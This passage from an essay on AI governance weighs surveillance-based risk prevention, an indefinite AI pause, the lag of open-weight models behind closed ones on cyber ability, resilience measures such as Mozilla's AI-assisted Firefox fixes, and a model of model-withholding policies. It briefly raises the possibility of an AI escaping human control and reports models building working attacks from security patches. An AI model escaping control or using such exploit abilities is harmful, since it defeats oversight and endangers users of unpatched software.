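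Apple is a poor guide to what a state would do with the same information, because Apple can't imprison people and answers to courts. Nielsen argues more convincingly that governments have usually built surveillance systems with little outside oversight, so they haven't tried obvious safeguards. But he doesn't offer a design, and nobody has shown that a system able to find one dangerous person among millions could guarantee such safeguards.

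The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that intense surveillance might create more people who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people Bostrom worries about, and that governments should therefore treat preventing totalitarianism as part of reducing the risk.

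A character in a novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. The effect also might not matter much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would lower the risk by 5 or 10%, so doubling the number should raise it by a similar amount. The objection is stronger against surveillance that oppresses people without catching many plotters.

Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments could identify and avoid lines of research that lead to dangerous inventions. He offers both ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies. Such a map could reduce the need to watch everyone, but attackers could also use it to find dangerous technologies, so governments would have to keep parts of it secret.

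Another difficulty is accuracy. If one person in a million is dangerous and the system wrongly accuses one innocent person in 1,000 each year, the world's police would have 8 million innocent suspects and at most 8,000 real ones. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but the system in this example would accuse at least a thousand.

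### Could the enforcers become the greater danger?

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a ban on advanced AI lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. An estimate of the human brain's computing power suggests to him that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023. Once trained, such an AI might run on consumer devices.

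Governments could make hardware more expensive, but Barnett thinks technical progress would cancel even a tenfold price increase in about a decade. Algorithms would improve too, through small experiments and published papers. He argues that to stop this, police worldwide would have to suppress what people normally regard as free speech. Every country would also have to take part, because any country that broke the ban could become extremely rich. He points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains much less by becoming one.

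A temporary ban may also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered some nuclear power stations to close for three months, and the closure became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expects something similar with AI, because nobody may ever be able to prove that a new system is safe. He adds that the habits people learn under such a regime could outlast it, just as communist rule still influences how people vote in eastern Germany.

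Other opponents of a pause go further and argue that an organisation strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could make tyranny permanent, a catastrophe as irreversible as the one the ban was meant to prevent. If AI systems come to do much of the world's thinking, a government that chooses which models may exist would have unusual power over its citizens, even if it never read their messages.

Barnett says his conclusion is uncertain and that he is not accusing supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was far too weak. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and people who think human extinction is likely will accept more surveillance than he does.

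His argument is strongest against a ban meant to last for generations, and it assumes that hardware keeps improving during the ban. A treaty that stopped work on better chips would delay the point at which anyone could train a dangerous model cheaply, but officials would have to watch more researchers to enforce it. Plan A would use chip controls for a limited period, so it might end before inspectors needed to enter people's homes, if governments gave up their powers on time.

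Alexander replies that power may become concentrated even without regulation. If AI companies continue to race, one of them could win control of much of the economy, and its government might then take over the company or merge with it. Plan A is meant to prevent this by letting many companies in several countries stay close to the frontier. Plan A predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

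This is a fair answer to critics who compare regulation with a world in which nobody has too much power. But Plan A would spread AI among many companies while giving the US and Chinese governments the ability to halt those companies' chips, so its protection against tyranny depends on the two governments continuing to restrain each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government, partly because it has no police force and nuclear material is in a limited number of buildings. An AI agency could work in much the same way as long as the chips it needed to count were in data centres, but it would need very different powers if they were in people's homes.

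## Is a limit worth enforcing if it only delays the spread?

Most of the limits examined so far could at best delay the spread of a dangerous model, and some would need intrusive powers to do even that. Whether such a limit is worth enforcing depends on how long the delay lasts, whom it affects and what people do with the time.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

When a developer keeps its best model closed, the public has to wait for an equally good open-weight model. Epoch AI measures that wait with an index that combines many test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some secret so that developers cannot train for them. It examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the best open-weight model in June.

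Two other studies look only at cyber abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is a newer Epoch AI analysis by Barry. The table gives their results from 2026.

| Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
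| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a secret one in which the model rewrites programs in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It also warned that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.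 CAISI avoided this problem by running the models itself.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag also depends on its statistical rule. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beats the older closed one in at least 5% of simulations that account for uncertainty in the scores. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the average lag from four months to six.

A model can also lag more in one ability than in another. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on 70 short cyber tasks, but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A test can also show no lag if it leaves out some closed models. A November test by the Israeli firm A Security included none of Anthropic's models. In that test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws and did at least as well as every closed model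 included, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

All these figures are for the best open-weight models, which few people can run. Hobbyists wait longer than companies with servers for models of similar ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports September data from Mozilla in which the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a 2025 study found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

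The lag suggests how much delay one developer or country can achieve by withholding a model while others remain free to publish. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Judging by that one test, the restriction kept the ability from the public for about four months. If China had also forbidden publication, the delay would have been longer.

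### The case for resilience

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think non-proliferation can delay the spread of AI by a few months at most, so governments should focus on resilience. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. States could at least partly enforce it because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match a leading model within months.

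They are right about finished models but less so about training, where chips are a physical bottleneck. Chips are a weaker bottleneck than uranium, because better algorithms keep reducing the number needed, while physics sets a minimum for the uranium in a bomb.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the controls to grow. A government that found its first measures too weak would have to restrict open weights and then online access to capable closed models. It might then require approval for every new model or limit researchers' movement between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of controls to specify where they would stop. They add that nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years, whereas each new digital technology with dangerous uses could lead to demands for more powers.

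After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that its powers were too weak. In 1997 it adopted a stronger inspection agreement that states could choose to accept.

In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every control. They argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that is only predicted, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They regard American chip export controls as modest, and they accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

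Their main evidence for resilience comes from cybersecurity. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, caused billions of dollars in damage, but governments did not restrict access to the internet. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and got better at distributing repairs. Fuzzers, which feed software unexpected inputs to make it fail, have for years found far more flaws than any person could. Anyone can download them, but defenders had an advantage because they had better access to their own systems.

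The change caused some disruption. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they want governments to pay for testing and repairs at organisations that cannot afford them.

For biology, they recommend that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, that governments track dangerous materials, and that trusted experts use AI to try to make dangerous compounds, in order to find gaps in these checks. These measures would also help against attackers who do not use AI. But they are more a way to prevent harm at a different chokepoint than a way to withstand it, and controls at that chokepoint burden fewer innocent people than a ban on models would.

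This plan's weakness is that governments have not carried it out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies and companies, which the American federal government handles badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can often do it alone. If resilience takes years to organise, a delay of some months becomes more useful, provided the work has started.

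### What defenders can do in a few months

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best-documented example of a defender using it. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security flaws that the model had found. Work with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change partly to better methods of directing AI models and filtering their reports.

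Others besides Firefox also benefited. jyn's *a year to fix security* describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak helped companies, governments and charities repair their software before open-weight models could find the same flaws.

However, a repair protects people only after they install it. In an October experiment, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model can therefore make the repair process more dangerous, because attackers can see from every published fix where to look.

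Firefox is also an easier case than most, since its security engineers are paid and it can update itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits software that one company repairs for everybody, while Papadatos's fits organisations that have to install each repair themselves.

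### Harms that society cannot absorb

Supporters of limits argue that resilience is not enough against the worst harms, because a company can restore its files after a cyberattack but nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic. Even for these harms, a delay reduces the danger only if defences improve in the meantime.

Suppose a published model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe every month until a defence is ready, such as screening by every DNA supplier. If the developer publishes today and the defence will take 24 months, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 21%. Delaying publication by six months lowers it to about 17%. Finishing the defence six months early has the same effect, and doing both lowers the chance to about 11%. But if nobody starts work on the defence until the model is public, a delay only postpones the same 21% risk.

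Delay and resilience therefore work best together. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about neglected defences supports combining a limit with defensive work as much as it supports dropping the limit.

### Delaying access or preventing a model

Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months applies to access to capabilities that some company already has. A limit on training, by contrast, is meant to prevent anyone from having the model. With no leading model to imitate or steal, other developers would probably take longer to produce one. Scher and colleagues consider a case like this and estimate that a third country would need a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both stopped.

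The distinction matters most to people who fear that an AI could escape human control. Keeping such a model's weights private would not remove the danger, because the developer's own copy could escape. Only a decision not to train it, or a reliable way to make it safe, would help.

A training limit could fail if a single discovery made training much cheaper, and governments might not notice until they had passed a point of no return. A limit also deprives defenders of the models it prevents. If nobody had trained Mythos Preview, Mozilla would have had to find those 271 flaws by other means, although attackers would have lacked the model too. The time gained by a delay would be most useful for defences that do not need a stronger AI, such as DNA screening.

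### Whom does withholding delay?

If the model already exists, its developer has to decide who may use it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies mathematically:

- keep the model closed and control access to it;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later;
- publish the weights at once with safeguards;
- publish them at once with few restrictions.

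The policies affect three groups. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, can try to steal the weights, distil the model or use a rival's. Defenders can look for a substitute, but many have less money than these attackers and have to obey the law. Opportunistic attackers use only what is easy to get.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute for the model at a constant rate, λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still not having a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model doesn't help those who would have found a substitute by then, so its expected benefit to a group after t years is q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to that group.

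In the paper's illustrative case, the rate of finding a substitute, λ, is 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After the model has been withheld for one year, there is a 39% chance that attackers still have no substitute and a 50% chance that defenders have none. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it then helps defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances of having no substitute are 82% and 22%, and publication adds almost four times as much to attackers' abilities as to defenders'. Publishing a model that is much more useful for attack than for defence can also favour attackers, even when they find substitutes faster.

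Opportunistic attackers strengthen the case for withholding a model because they would rarely find a substitute, so publication gives them nearly its full benefit. The calculation includes the harm they would do and a separate term for irreversible losses. If either is large enough, withholding is the better policy no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Large benefits from open use, such as privacy and competition, can make publication the better policy instead.

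Commey ran the comparison on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 8% of cases when the ranges were narrower and in 32% when they were wider.

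The calculation is more useful for judging a head start. Defenders benefit if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which the selected defenders finish their work, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the head start in years. In Commey's illustrative case μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. A head start of six months then succeeds about 60% of the time, and even an unlimited one succeeds only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

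*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks may be enough to find out how dangerous a model is, but on these assumptions it would be enough to protect people only about 9% of the time.

### If others publish anyway

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption fails when a rival releases a model openly, because both groups can download it on the same day. If an American developer withholds a model and a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent one six months later, withholding can prevent misuse only during those six months. Withholding helps if defenders can use the American model in the meantime, as Mozilla did. It may do harm if the developer shuts defenders out while a hostile state has a stolen copy.

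Commey reaches a similar result for a state that already has a substitute. Withholding AI doesn't reduce that state's abilities, so it makes sense only if the misuse and irreversible losses it prevents among other people outweigh what defenders give up. The case for a short limit is therefore strongest when the limit keeps out opportunistic attackers but admits many defenders, because a ban that also covers hospitals and software maintainers wastes much of the delay.

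Developers are not neutral judges of this balance, because they have money at stake either way and the victims of misuse suffer most of the harm.

None of Commey's rates were measured, and they cannot be worked out from the published lags. A six-month lag between two release dates does not show how long a particular criminal group or hospital has to wait, because each also needs hardware and skilled staff. No one knows how many people would attack only if a model were public, or how long defenders typically take to turn access into working protection. Developers and defenders could start recording how long defenders take now. A delay of a few months has already proved useful for a browser that updates itself, but DNA screening that depends on a new law could still be waiting for a legislature to vote when the delay ends.
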